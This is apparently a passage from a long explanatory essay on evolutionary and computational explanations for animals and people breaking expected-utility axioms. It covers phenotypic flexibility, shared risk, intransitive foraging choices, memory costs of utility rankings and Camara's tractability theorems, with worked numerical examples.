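Animals can also have reason to break the independence axiom when all the risk is idiosyncratic. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* (Sadowski and Sarver, 2020) studies phenotypic flexibility, the ability of an adult animal to change its body quickly and reversibly. Some amphibious fish alter their muscles, skin and breathing organs when they move onto land, sometimes within minutes. Galápagos marine iguanas can shrink by up to 20% when food becomes scarce during an El Niño.

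Suppose a fish can prepare its body for either water or land, and leaves 4 offspring if it prepares for the right one and 1 if it prepares for the wrong one. If it knows where it will be, it can leave 4 offspring in either place. But if each is equally likely and it must prepare before it finds out which, it can expect only 2.5. Independence requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either, but this fish should avoid the mixture. Adaptive coin-flipping also violates independence, but by making a mixture better than either option.

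Flexibility can even produce the common-ratio effect. Suppose an animal can adopt one of two bodies before it knows how much food it will find, and the number of offspring it leaves depends on both:

| | No food | 3 units of food | 4 units of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body suited to plenty | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Frugal body | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the animal can get 3 units for sure, it should adopt the body suited to plenty and leave 4 offspring. An 80% chance of 4 units gives 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6 expected offspring with the same body, and fewer with the frugal one, so the animal should take the sure food. If we divide both chances by four, the frugal body becomes the better choice for both options. A 25% chance of 3 units gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 expected offspring, and a 20% chance of 4 units gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The animal should now take the riskier option, as people typically do,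 and it maximises its expected offspring both times.

Sadowski and Sarver show that their model includes a version of the probability-weighting theory as a special case, which brings it closer than Robson's to explaining the violations seen in laboratories. But a rat can't rebuild its muscles between lever presses, so the explanation needs either a faster adjustment or a habit that evolved for slower and more important choices. Sadowski and Sarver's model allows for hidden actions as well as changes to the body. A person who buys insurance before taking a risk prepares in a similar way, and perhaps so does a jay that stores food. If an experimenter could see these preparations and include them in the description of each outcome, the animal's choices would again fit expected utility.

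Sadowski and Sarver also consider animals that receive information before they choose. Suppose that each year a random half of a bird population lands in a valley and the other half on a hillside. Valley birds can leave 2 offspring for sure or take a gamble that gives them 5 in a dry year and 1 in a wet one. Dry and wet years are equally common, and hillside birds have no choice. If hillside birds leave 1 offspring in a dry year and 5 in a wet one, valley birds should gamble, because the population will then average 3 offspring per bird every year. If they play safe, it will grow by a factor of only 2.29 a year on average. But if hillside birds also leave 5 offspring in a dry year and 1 in a wet one, valley birds should play safe, because the population will then grow by an average factor of 2.29 a year instead of 2.24.

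A valley bird's best choice therefore depends on what it would have got on the hillside, even though it can no longer go there. This conflicts with Gustafsson's principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available. Selection favours choosing this way because other birds with the same genes did land on the hillside.

### Continuous breeding, age and inherited luck

Robson's result partly depends on how animals reproduce. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, modelled a population in which births and deaths happen continuously. In their model, selection favours the same attitude to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk when the environment alters birth and death rates. It favours extra caution about aggregate risk only when natural disasters suddenly cut the population.

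Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, show that this doesn't contradict the earlier result. A population that multiplies by 1 or 9 a year has a continuous growth rate of 0 or 2.2, since e^2.2 ≈ 9. These rates average 1.1, which corresponds to multiplying by 3 a year, as in Robson's model. The fluctuation appears to reduce growth when compared with a steady factor of 5, the average of the two factors, but not when compared with a steady rate of 1.1.

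The right comparison depends on the animal's life cycle. If newborns could breed at once, those born early in a good spell would have offspring of their own before it ended, and this extra population growth could make up for the bad spells. But most animals need time to mature, and Robson and Samuelson found that if animals can't breed until a certain age, aggregate risk to their fertility slows population growth again.

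But aggregate risk isn't always harmful. Robson and Samuelson found that when conditions change only rarely, shared changes in fertility at young ages can speed up population growth, while those at old ages slow it. Shared changes in mortality speed up growth at young and old ages alike. They conclude that selection should make individuals seek aggregate income risk when young and become averse to it with age.

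Disasters can reduce a population's long-run growth far more than their effect on individual risk suggests. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, consider a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year and leaves 3% of the population alive. It adds about one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death but lowers the population's long-run growth rate by about 3.5 percentage points. They cite genetic evidence that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. But the population apparently stayed that low for about 100,000 years, so its decline doesn't closely resemble the brief, independent catastrophes in their model.

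Idiosyncratic risk can also persist within families, for example if offspring settle in their parents' territory. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* calls this heritable risk. In the extreme case, every descendant of a risky animal that left 9 offspring would also leave 9. These lucky lines would soon make up nearly all of the risky type, which would then grow by a factor of almost 9 a year instead of 5. Selection would favour the gamble even over a sure 8 offspring.

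### Do people treat shared risks differently?

Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested Robson's prediction. Participants chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. Participants earned money for every box if it missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Someone who cared only about average earnings would have stacked 25 boxes. Participants who played alone stacked 19.5 on average.

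In another version, each participant's choice also set the stack height for 30 other people, and one laser shot decided everyone's payment. Participants took slightly less risk. Oprea and Robalino measured caution by fitting the utility function x^r, where a lower r means more caution. The average r was 0.738 when people played alone and fell by 0.0118 when they shared the risk. The drop was statistically significant and about as large as the difference in r between men and women, but it would lower the best stack by only about a fifth of a box.

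A third version tested whether participants simply disliked gambling with other people's money. They chose only for themselves but saw the stacks of 30 other people and faced the same laser shot. They again took less risk than when they played alone. In a fourth version, the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so shots that hit the other stacks tended to miss it. Participants then took slightly, but not significantly, more risk than when they played alone. Merely seeing other people's choices therefore doesn't seem to explain the caution.

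The results agree with Robson's prediction but don't show that the preference evolved for the reason he gives. In a large population, sharing a risk with 30 others has almost no effect on a type's growth, so Robson and Robalino have to assume that people apply a rule of thumb even to small groups. A wish to do better than others, whether evolved or learned, would also make winning less attractive when everyone else wins. The experiment contradicts expected utility only if people care only about their own payment, because the axioms allow a person's utility to depend on what others receive.

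### Context effects from hedging

Hedging against aggregate risk could also produce context effects. Suppose dry and wet years are equally common, and animals choose between a safe patch that yields 2.8 offspring every year and a dry-year patch that yields 5 in a dry year and 1 in a wet one. The type grows fastest if each animal chooses the dry-year patch 14% of the time. Now add a wet-year patch that yields 1 in a dry year and 5 in a wet one. If the animals split evenly between the dry-year and wet-year patches, they average 3 offspring every year, so the type grows fastest when none of them chooses the safe patch. Adding the wet-year patch therefore raises the dry-year patch's share from 14% to 50%, which violates regularity.

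This can't explain the hummingbirds' response to the decoy, at least if the decoy was worse than the small, sweet flower in every kind of year. A decoy like that offers no hedge, so adding it shouldn't change how the birds choose between the other flowers.

Hedging can produce cycles too. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of year, in which patch A yields 1, 2 and 9 offspring, patch B yields 2, 9 and 1, and patch C yields 9, 1 and 2. When only two patches are available, the type grows fastest if its members choose B over A, A over C, and C over B, each 57% of the time. The majority choices form a cycle, although each animal is following the best policy for its type. The three frequencies add up to 1.71, and tastes that shift between consistent rankings can produce any sum up to 2, so an experimenter could not use the sum to distinguish this policy from shifting tastes.

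## Can the best foraging policy produce intransitive choices?

An animal that never randomises, faces no shared risks and collects food as fast as it can may still choose in a cycle. The cycles that come from hedging, by contrast, appear only in the average choices of a type whose members choose at random. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) showed this in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, with a model of a forager whose options appear and disappear. The forager chooses in a cycle because that is the best it can do. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), Trimmer says that people who saw such choices in the past assumed that the animal was poorly adapted to the task, or that finding the best answer took too much computation. Neither is true of the forager in the model.

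### How the cycle arises

The forager eats one item at a time. Each kind of item has an energy content and a handling time, during which the animal can't take anything else. Eating doesn't use an item up, but in each unit of time an available item may vanish and a missing one may return. One of the paper's examples has three items:

| Item | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time | Chance of vanishing | Chance of returning |
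|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

A and C last only about two units of time, so the animal must take them immediately or lose them. B lasts about 1,000 units, long enough for many meals.

Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, simplify the example so we can do the sums by hand. They assume that A and C always vanish after one unit of time, that B stays permanently if it is there at the start, and that nothing absent at the start appears later. The next table gives the most energy the animal can collect in 20 units of time, depending on what it eats first.

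| Items available | A first | B first | C first | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | 32 | – | B |
| B and C | – | 32 | 34 | C |
| A and C | 20 | – | 18 | A |
| A, B and C | 20 | 32 | 34 | C |

An animal that starts with B can eat it four times, which gives 4 × 8 = 32. An animal that starts with C can then eat B twice, which gives 18 + 16 = 34, but if B is missing it has nothing to eat for the last ten units and gets only 18. Dividing by 20 gives the rates of intake, which are 1.6 for B against 1.0 for A, 1.7 for C against 1.6 for B, and 1.0 for A against 0.9 for C. The animal therefore takes B over A, C over B, and A over C.

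In the last row, B is added to A and C, and the animal switches from A to C, although it doesn't eat B first. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also violates regularity, since adding B raises the probability of choosing C from 0 to 1.

### The price of time

The choices are the same with the original probabilities. To see why, we can give each item a score equal to its energy minus the food that the animal could have collected while eating it:

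score = e − c × h,

where e is the energy, h is the handling time and c is what a unit of time would otherwise earn. When B is available, c is about 1.6, because the animal could be eating B. The scores are then −12 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. When B is missing, hardly anything else turns up and c falls to about 0.05. A now scores 19 and C 17.5, so the animal should take the bigger, slower meal.

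For any single value of c, the scores rank all the items consistently. The cycle arises because c depends on the menu. The University of Bristol paper *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* identifies two premises in the model: current options must indicate which options are likely soon, and at least one item must take a different time to handle from the others. If the menu gave no information about future options, c would be the same for every menu. If every item took the same time to handle, c × h would be the same for all of them, and the animal should always take the one with the most energy.

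A missing item can also change the best choice if it is likely to return soon. Suppose A and B will both vanish after one helping. If no other food is coming, the animal should choose A, which gives 20 units of energy, over B, which gives 8. But if C will return briefly in five units of time, the animal should eat B and then C, which gives 26 units of energy in 15 units of time, because eating A would keep it busy until C had gone again. An experimenter who recorded only the items on offer would see the animal reverse its preference between A and B with no change in the menu.

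The same logic can apply to people. The Bristol account describes a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. House A may be a worse purchase than house B when only those two are for sale, but the best purchase when house C is also for sale, because the houses take different times to renovate.

An animal that always ranked the items by energy per unit of time (C, then B, then A) would choose wrongly only when A and C were available without B. If the items in the paper's example come and go independently, that happens about once in two million units of time. The animal would then lose roughly 1.5 units of energy out of the roughly 1.6 million it collects in that time. Selection against such a small error would be negligible. The example proves that a cycle can be the best policy, but selection would appreciably favor one only if A and C often appeared together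 without B, perhaps because both ripened in the same weather.

Ranking items by energy per unit of time would also be easier than following the best policy, which requires the animal to know how long each item tends to last. The inconsistent animal here uses more information than the consistent one, so limited computing power wouldn't explain why a real forager shows this cycle, though it could explain the cycle's absence.

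### An option held in reserve

An option can also affect a choice by protecting the animal against later bad luck. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* that this insurance can make intransitive choices the fittest ones.

Suppose a bird must find a meal within two days or starve. If it eats on the first day, it can hide on the second. It can feed at one site each day, and any site open on the first day is also open on the second.

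| Site | Risk that a predator kills the bird | Chance of a meal if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30% |
| B | 10% | 50% |
| C | 15% | 100% |

With only A and B open, the bird should start with B. Its chance of surviving both days is then 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 65%, where 0.45 is its chance of surviving and eating at B on the second day. Starting with A and going to B if it finds no food gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 ≈ 62%.

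With only B and C open, the bird should go straight to C, which gives it an 85% chance. Trying B first gives about 83%, because the bird takes a risk at B and may then have to take another at C. But with only A and C open, it should start with A. If it finds nothing there, it can still go to C the next day, so its chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 90%. The bird therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

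When all three sites are open, the best plan is again to start with A and keep C in reserve. Adding C to A and B makes the bird switch from B to A, which violates regularity. The bird can start at a safe site with poor prospects because it is certain to have somewhere to feed on the second day.

If an animal's reserves rise and fall over a longer period, such a reversal can appear only at intermediate reserves. An animal with high reserves should choose the safest option whether or not the dangerous one is available. An animal close to starvation should choose the dangerous option when it is available. At intermediate reserves, the dangerous option is mainly a fallback, and having it lets the animal take less risk now.

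This differs from the problem of hunger in the starling experiments, because the bird in the example is equally hungry every time it makes its first choice, but its ability to cope with being hungrier tomorrow changes. Giving the birds extra food to equalise their intake before the test would therefore not remove the effect. The 2014 model produces intransitive choices even though its forager's internal state never changes, and the Bristol account describes the model's result as more general for that reason.

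### Are these really violations?

The economist Herbert Gintis told Nature News that the 2014 results were neither anomalous nor surprising. In his view, the choices only seem to break the rules because there are really more than three options once the model includes the probabilities that items will appear or disappear.

Huneman and Martens develop this objection with a story from the economist Amartya Sen. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. He then adds that you could have cocaine instead, and you decide to stay at home. Your preference between tea and home seems to have reversed, but you have also learned something about your host. Tea with a respectable acquaintance and tea with a cocaine user are different outcomes, and you may consistently rank staying at home between them.

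Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed separating the objects of choice from the objects of preference to deal with such cases. Applied to the forager, the distinction leaves three items to choose from but four outcomes to rank:

1. C, then B twice: 34 units of energy
2. B four times: 32
3. A: 20
4. C, then nothing: 18.

The animal always picks the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. With only A and C on offer, it can reach only the two lowest-ranked outcomes, so it takes A. When B is also available, taking C leads to the first outcome instead of the last, so it takes C. The ranking of outcomes is complete and transitive, and the cycle disappears. The bird with three feeding sites is consistent in the same way if we rank two-day plans by the chance of survival.

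The objection doesn't change what either animal should do. Gintis and the modellers could agree on every choice in the tables, and an experimenter who offered the items in pairs would still record a cycle. The redescription therefore supports Trimmer's claim that an individual with intransitive choices isn't necessarily making errors, but it rules out the stronger conclusion that selection can favour having no consistent ranking of outcomes. Huneman and Martens think true inconsistency is more likely to be a by-product of decision rules that usually serve an animal well. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) also discusses this explanation.

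A menu can carry information about the quality of the options as well as about the future. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan played synthetic male calls to female túngara frogs and found that a decoy call changed the females' preference between two others. Natenzon (2023) argues that the frogs may still be rational, because they are uncertain about the calls and some pairs are easier to compare than others. For example, a female that can't tell which of two males is better may hear clearly that one of them is better than the decoy. That is some evidence that he is the better of the two, so she could sensibly choose him even if she would never choose the decoy.

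### The price of a finer description

We can make any behaviour count as consistent if we describe the outcomes finely enough. For the jay in the money pump, whose preferences formed a cycle, we could say that "a raisin when the alternative is a peanut" and "a raisin when the alternative is suet" are different outcomes. No outcome would then appear on more than one menu, so no two choices could conflict. The jay would count as consistent, but it would still lose its sunflower seeds to the trader.

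Sugden (1991) identifies the same danger in economics. If rational-choice theory only records patterns in what people choose, anyone who fits those patterns is rational by definition. He is interested in a theory that tells people how they ought to choose, because then the claim that they tend to choose rationally is substantive.

One measure of how much flexibility a redescription adds to a theory is the number of rankings it needs. The forager's choices need only two rankings, one that puts C above B and B above A when B is available, and one that puts A above C when it isn't. But ten items can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and a theory that allowed a separate ranking for each menu could fit any choices.

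The foraging model avoids this problem because it predicts how the menu should affect the animal's choice. In the simplified version, adding B makes the animal switch from A to C because two helpings of B add 16 units of energy. If each helping contained less than 1 unit, C and two helpings of B would give less than 20 units, so the animal should keep taking A. An animal that switched in that case would refute the explanation. Describing an option as "a raisin when the alternative is suet" yields no such prediction, because the raisin has the same effect on the jay whether or not the suet is available.

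Explanations based on future food are also easy to invent after the fact. Huneman and Martens cite an experiment in which rufous hummingbirds chose the flower with less variable nectar when offered two, but the one with intermediate variability when offered three. Someone could argue that a third flower is a sign of plentiful food, so the birds can risk a gamble. This only restates the result until somebody measures whether a third flower predicts plentiful food. Huneman and Martens similarly consider it open to the charge of being ad hoc to explain inconsistency as the downside of a decision rule that saves effort, unless quantitative models and evidence support the explanation.

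Defenders of optimality models accept that they revise their models when animals depart from them. *Irrational choice and the value of information*, a paper on starlings, argues that such departures can be used to build better models. It also argues that the objection that optimisation is too hard for an animal is fair when applied to the process inside the animal, but not to models of what selection has produced. This defence is reasonable as long as the revised model predicts something new.

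### An experiment that could tell the difference

An experiment to test the foraging explanation has to separate what is on offer now from what the animal expects to find later. In most settings the two go together, so a change in preference could come from either. An experimenter could train animals with signals that show whether B will be available after the first item, and vary this independently of whether B is on the current menu. With the energies and handling times from the example, an animal that maximises its intake should choose as follows:

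| | B available later | B not available later |
|---|---|---|
| B on offer now | C | A |
| B not on offer now | C | A |

The choice depends only on the column. If the sight or smell of B directly changed how the animal valued A and C, the choice would depend on the row instead. Animals that can eat B later will also be better fed, so the experimenter would have to equalise their intake, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues did with their starlings. To test the insurance explanation, the experimenter would have to vary only whether a reliable food source was available after a failure.

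None of the animal experiments described so far separated these two factors. Tanya Latty, who found context effects in slime moulds, told Nature News that the model had given her ideas for experiments. She said researchers could train animals to forage for items that differ in how likely they are to disappear and reappear. She also suggested that animals in nature rarely meet all their options at once, so they may have evolved to decide whether to eat an item or keep looking, rather than to choose between items side by side.

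Experiments in which A, B and C are always available in their pairs are unlikely to reveal the cycle. An animal that maximised its intake would take the item in each pair with more energy per unit of time, so its choices would be transitive. A jay that had learned to expect the same two tubes of raisins would therefore have no reason to choose in this kind of cycle, unless it was following a habit suited to food that is only sometimes available.

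Some tests couldn't have produced a violation of this kind even if the menu did predict the future. Starlings that had learned about five options differing in the delay before food, or six differing in the probability of a reward, chose consistently from both pairs and trios. Both a fixed ranking and the foraging model predict this result. If two options give the same food, the one with the shorter delay is better however valuable time is, and if they have the same delay, the one with the higher probability of reward is always better. A useful test needs a large, slow meal and a smaller, quicker one, like A and C, so that the best choice depends on what the animal could do with the time it saves.

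The worms that Iwanir and colleagues tested are the hardest case for this explanation. Each worm made only one choice, so it had no later choice to prepare for. The cycle came from interference between two odours in the worms' sensory neurons. That interference could still be an adaptation if, where worms live, the smell of diacetyl predicts that following trimethylthiazole will be a waste of time. To show this, someone would have to measure which foods worms find near the two smells, and how long those foods last.

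## Is a consistent utility ordering expensive to store and use?

Odours may interfere with each other in the worms' neurons because 302 neurons are too few to keep a consistent ranking of smells, and not because the interference is an adaptation. To judge that explanation, for worms or any other animal, we need to know what a consistent ranking requires. An animal has to build the ranking from its own experience or from inherited tastes, store it, work out the value of each option it meets, and update the ranking when conditions change. Storing the ranking takes few resources, but some of the other tasks can become impossibly large when options come in combinations.

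### Storage

One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten foods have 3,628,800 possible orders, leaving out ties, so about 22 bits are enough to specify one. An animal with an arbitrary pattern of choices would need one bit for each of the 45 pairs. For 100 foods, a ranking takes about 525 bits and arbitrary choices take 4,950. The gap grows because transitivity lets the animal infer most of its choices from others instead of storing them.

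Arbitrary context effects would take far more memory to store than a consistent ordering. If an animal's favourite on each menu that could be made from ten foods were unrelated to its favourites on the others, it would need about 2,290 bits to store them all.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, puts the comparison in terms of cost. If it costs d to specify the right choice for one pair, then N options cost

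d × N(N − 1)/2.

An animal could instead store a utility for each option, at a cost of c each, and pay a fixed cost C for the extra capacity to compare them. The total is then

C + c × N.

Suppose d and c are both 1 and C is 20. With five options, the list of pairs has a lower total than utilities (10 against 25). With ten options, utilities have the lower total (30 against 45), and with 100 options the totals are 120 for utilities and 4,950 for the list.

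Real inconsistencies are less arbitrary than this. The jays' cycle fits a rule of going deeper only for at least two extra raisins, which requires a jay to store one number, however many tubes it meets. But a jay could also choose consistently by storing one number, a fixed penalty per centimetre of depth, and subtracting the total penalty from the number of raisins. Selection for lower memory use would therefore not favour the jays' rule over the consistent one.

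### Ranking foods that no ancestor met

Transitivity also makes a ranking quicker to build. An animal that relies on it can put ten foods in order with at most 22 well-chosen comparisons instead of 45. For 100 foods, a standard sorting method needs at most 573 comparisons instead of 4,950.

Each comparison may still take a lot of experience, especially if the animal has to judge foods by how many offspring they help it produce. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the opposite odds. An animal that tries each once, then sticks with whichever yielded more offspring and breaks ties at random, will choose B a third of the time. Its final choice will yield 14/9 offspring on average, compared with 15/9 for an animal born preferring A. If the two types started in equal numbers and this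 difference recurred every generation, the animals born preferring A would be about twice as numerous as the others after ten generations.

An inherited taste works because natural selection has, in effect, tested it on many ancestors. But selection can't prepare an animal separately for every situation. Suppose a bird looks for three foods at five sites, and each food may be common or rare at each site. There are 32,768 possible combinations, most of which no ancestor will have met, and a bird with a separate instinct for each would need that many instructions. If it instead inherits a sense of how valuable each food is and learns where the foods are, it can manage with a few numbers and a memory of the sites.

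This is Robson's main explanation for why utility functions evolved. He compares natural selection to an employer who can't foresee what will happen on the job and so gives the employee goals rather than detailed orders. He also compares an animal to the chess program Deep Blue, which could search only a limited number of moves ahead in most positions. The program scored each position by its pieces and their arrangement, so it could evaluate positions that had never occurred in any game. Similarly, an animal that values sugar can rank a fruit its ancestors never encountered.

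In one of Robson's models, an animal chooses repeatedly between two sources of food with unknown yields. A simple rule that uses an inherited utility function produces the most offspring, and any rule that copes with such novelty must choose as if it used that function. Here consistency helps an animal act well on limited information. The inherited values don't have to be exact for the argument to hold, just as a chess program can play well with a rough score.

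### Twenty questions

An animal could also rank options without storing any utilities, by going through a checklist. Suppose a monkey compares two fruits by checking first for safety, then ripeness, then distance, and stops at the first difference. It will choose a safe, ripe fruit that is far away over a safe, unripe one nearby, because they first differ in ripeness.

The monkey chooses as if it gave a fruit 4 points for being safe, 2 for being ripe and 1 for being near. The first fruit would score 6 and the second 5. Since the scores are ordinary numbers, the choices can never form a cycle.

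A monkey with a checklist of three yes-or-no questions can sort fruits into eight classes. Each further question can double the number, so twenty can separate 1,048,576 options. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, conclude that checklists are a fast way of maximising utility. The monkey rarely needs the whole list. If each question splits the options evenly and independently of the others, the monkey needs only about two questions, on average, to choose between two fruits picked at random.

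Mandler (2015), in *Rational agents are the quickest*, proves a more general result. An agent in his model goes through a sequence of criteria, and the first one that ranks a pair decides the choice. The number of groups each criterion can sort options into may be limited, for example to two. Whatever the limit, every rational (complete and transitive) preference is produced by some sequence with the fewest possible criteria. For any other preference, there is some limit under which no such sequence produces it.

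The theorem directly challenges the idea that animals are inconsistent because consistency takes too much effort, but it concerns the number of criteria, not the time or energy needed to apply them. A monkey may see at once that a fruit is near but have to bite it to find out whether it is ripe. Real properties also overlap. If ripe fruits are always the sweet ones, checking for sweetness after ripeness doesn't help tell the fruits apart any further.

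The theorem also concerns rankings in general, and a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries may still violate the independence axiom. It describes a choice between two options, but an animal that has to find the best of a million may need 999,999 comparisons, even if each is quick.

### When options come in combinations

Menus of a million options arise easily because animals and people often choose several things together. Twenty goods that can each be taken or left form 1,048,576 possible bundles, and an arbitrary ranking of those bundles would take about 19 million bits to store. But if a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its contents, 20 numbers determine the whole ranking. If each pair of goods can also be worth more or less together than apart, as bread and butter are, we need another 190 numbers, one for each pair. If every combination can have its own value, we need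 more than a million numbers.

With 210 numbers, a person can still work out the value of any one bundle by adding up the relevant ones. Finding the best bundle may be much harder, because the value of each good depends on what else the person takes. If the goods didn't interact, the person could make 20 separate decisions, taking every good with a positive value.

Suppose a herbivore can eat any of 20 plants. Each is worth 1 unit to it, but some pairs contain toxins that together do 2 units of harm. The best diet is the largest set of plants with no harmful pair. The animal could find it by checking every possible diet, but each extra plant doubles the number of diets. At a million diets a second, this would take about a second for 20 plants and more than 36,000 years for 60.

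Better methods can rule out many diets without checking them, but no known method avoids this explosive growth in every case. Computer scientists call the problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. For example, if someone claims that 12 of the plants are safe together, we can check by looking at 66 pairs. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the steps grew with the square of the number of plants, 60 plants would take only nine times as long as 20.

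No one has proved the conjecture that no fast method exists, known as P ≠ NP, but 88% of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll supported it.

A limit on what the animal can take may make the search for the best combination hard even when values add up. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) describes a backpacker who can carry 265 units of weight and has ten items of different values and weights to choose from. Packing the items with the most value per unit of weight first gives a load of five items worth 322. The best load leaves out three of those five, adds a heavy one, and is worth 375. With ten items, we can find the best load by checking all 1,024 combinations, but the general problem is also NP-hard.

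### Camara's theorem

In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara asked which utility functions a chooser with limited time could actually maximise. In the model, a person makes many decisions whose outcomes may depend on the same uncertain events. The choices are tractable if some computer program could make them in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the menu's description. This limit is generous because it allows many programs that would be far too slow in practice.

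A version of Camara's proof with a jay shows where the difficulty comes from. The jay stores food at several sites, and at each site it can put the food either high in a tree or low down. Each kind of winter destroys all the food except in two places. The jay survives if it has food in at least one of them. Suppose there are three sites and four equally likely kinds of winter:

| Winter | Places where food survives |
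|---|---|
| 1 | Site 1 high, site 2 high |
| 2 | Site 1 low, site 2 low |
| 3 | Site 1 high, site 3 low |
| 4 | Site 2 high, site 3 high |

If the jay considers each site separately, it will store food high at sites 1 and 2, because at each of them food stored high survives two kinds of winter and food stored low survives only one. It will then starve in winter 2, whatever it does at site 3. But if it stores food high at sites 1 and 3 and low at site 2, it will survive every winter.

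With three sites, the jay has only eight plans to compare, but with 30 it has more than a billion. We can translate a well-known family of logic puzzles into the jay's problem. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and asks which statements should be true to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Each statement becomes a site, true and false become high and low, and each condition becomes a kind of winter. A jay that always found the best plan quickly could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

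Camara proves that the same difficulty arises for a wide range of utility functions. His first theorem assumes that the choices maximise expected utility, that they are tractable and that they are symmetric, meaning that only the amounts matter and not which decision they came from. If P ≠ NP, the utility function must then be a sum of separate terms, one for each decision:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

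Anyone with such a utility function can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. For an investor who cares only about total income, for example, the theorem allows only maximising average income and ignoring risk. If that investor is cautious about risk instead, they can't always maximise expected utility in a reasonable time.

Camara's second theorem drops the symmetry assumption, relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, and allows a limited amount of interaction between decisions. For example, someone might decide how many coats and how much sunscreen to buy for each place she could live, and then choose where to live. Once the place is fixed, she can plan the coats and the sunscreen separately.

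People seem to make decisions separately. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) sorted participants in several experiments by the model that best described their choices, and classified 68–78% of them as narrow bracketers and only 6–13% as people who considered their decisions together. This agrees with Camara's theorem but doesn't show that computational difficulty is the cause, since people may bracket narrowly out of habit or inattention.

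### Why breaking the axioms can pay

Narrow bracketing doesn't violate the expected-utility axioms. The jay that considers each site separately acts as if it maximised the expected number of surviving stores, although its fitness depends on at least one surviving. Camara's first two theorems therefore predict consistent choices that serve the wrong goal.

Under a further theorem, limited choosers have a reason to break the axioms. Suppose a bird makes 100 feeding decisions, and there are 102 equally likely kinds of year. In each decision, it can choose a special site or a common site. The special site yields one unit of food in only one kind of year, which is different for every decision. The common site always yields one unit in the remaining two kinds of year. Suppose the bird's fitness is the square root of its total food, so each extra unit adds less fitness than the last.

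Each common site looks better on its own because it yields food in twice as many kinds of year as a special site. A bird that chose all 100 common sites would get 100 units in two kinds of year and nothing in the rest, so its expected fitness would be (2 × √100)/102 ≈ 0.20. But it could reach 0.99 by choosing one common site and 99 special ones, which would give it one unit in all but one kind of year. With 10,000 decisions, a bird that considered each one separately would get about 2% of the best possible fitness.

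The bird could do much better with a simple procedure in which it makes the decisions one at a time, taking account of its earlier choices but ignoring later ones. It would choose a common site first. For the second decision, another common site would add √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 in two kinds of year, for a total of 0.83, while a special site would add 1 in one kind of year. It would therefore choose the special site, and it would do the same in every later decision, which gives it the best plan.

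Camara shows that this procedure always achieves at least half the best possible result when extra gains have diminishing value. But for many goals, including this square root, no tractable method that obeys the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result as the number of decisions grows. The proof assumes another conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

The one-at-a-time procedure breaks the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Camara also describes a method that computes both this procedure's plan and a consistent chooser's plan, then takes the better one. Its revealed preferences change with the menu, so it can produce something like a context effect.

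This is the best theoretical support for the idea that limited computation favours inconsistency, but its setting is very different from the one in the animal experiments. The theorem concerns menus made up of a great many decisions, while the worms, jays and hummingbirds had only two or three options. Camara notes that choosing from three options is easy if the chooser can calculate their utilities quickly. The theorem also doesn't predict the common-ratio effect or a cycle among three foods.

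It also places no limit on what a chooser can do with a fixed set of menus, because a program could store the right answers. Natural selection could likewise give an animal the right instinct for each situation its ancestors met often. Computational limits should therefore matter most in new and complicated situations, where Robson also expects a utility function to be most useful.

### The case against Savage's axioms

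Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski make a broader argument, aimed at the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices, so his axioms also constrain what the person believes.

Bossaerts and colleagues first question completeness, using the example of a shopper who can choose any combination of ten goods. The 1,024 possible bundles form 523,776 pairs, and a standard sorting method would need at most 9,217 comparisons to rank them all. Bossaerts and colleagues calculate that she may need 102,247,563 comparisons, but that is the number of ways to rank ten items when ties are allowed.

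They also argue that the number of comparisons would often exceed the number of neurons in the brain, about 86 billion. But a person can have a preference without making or storing a comparison. Someone who values 20 goods separately and adds up the values has a complete and transitive ranking of more than a million bundles. Those 20 numbers determine about 550 billion comparisons, over six times the number of neurons.

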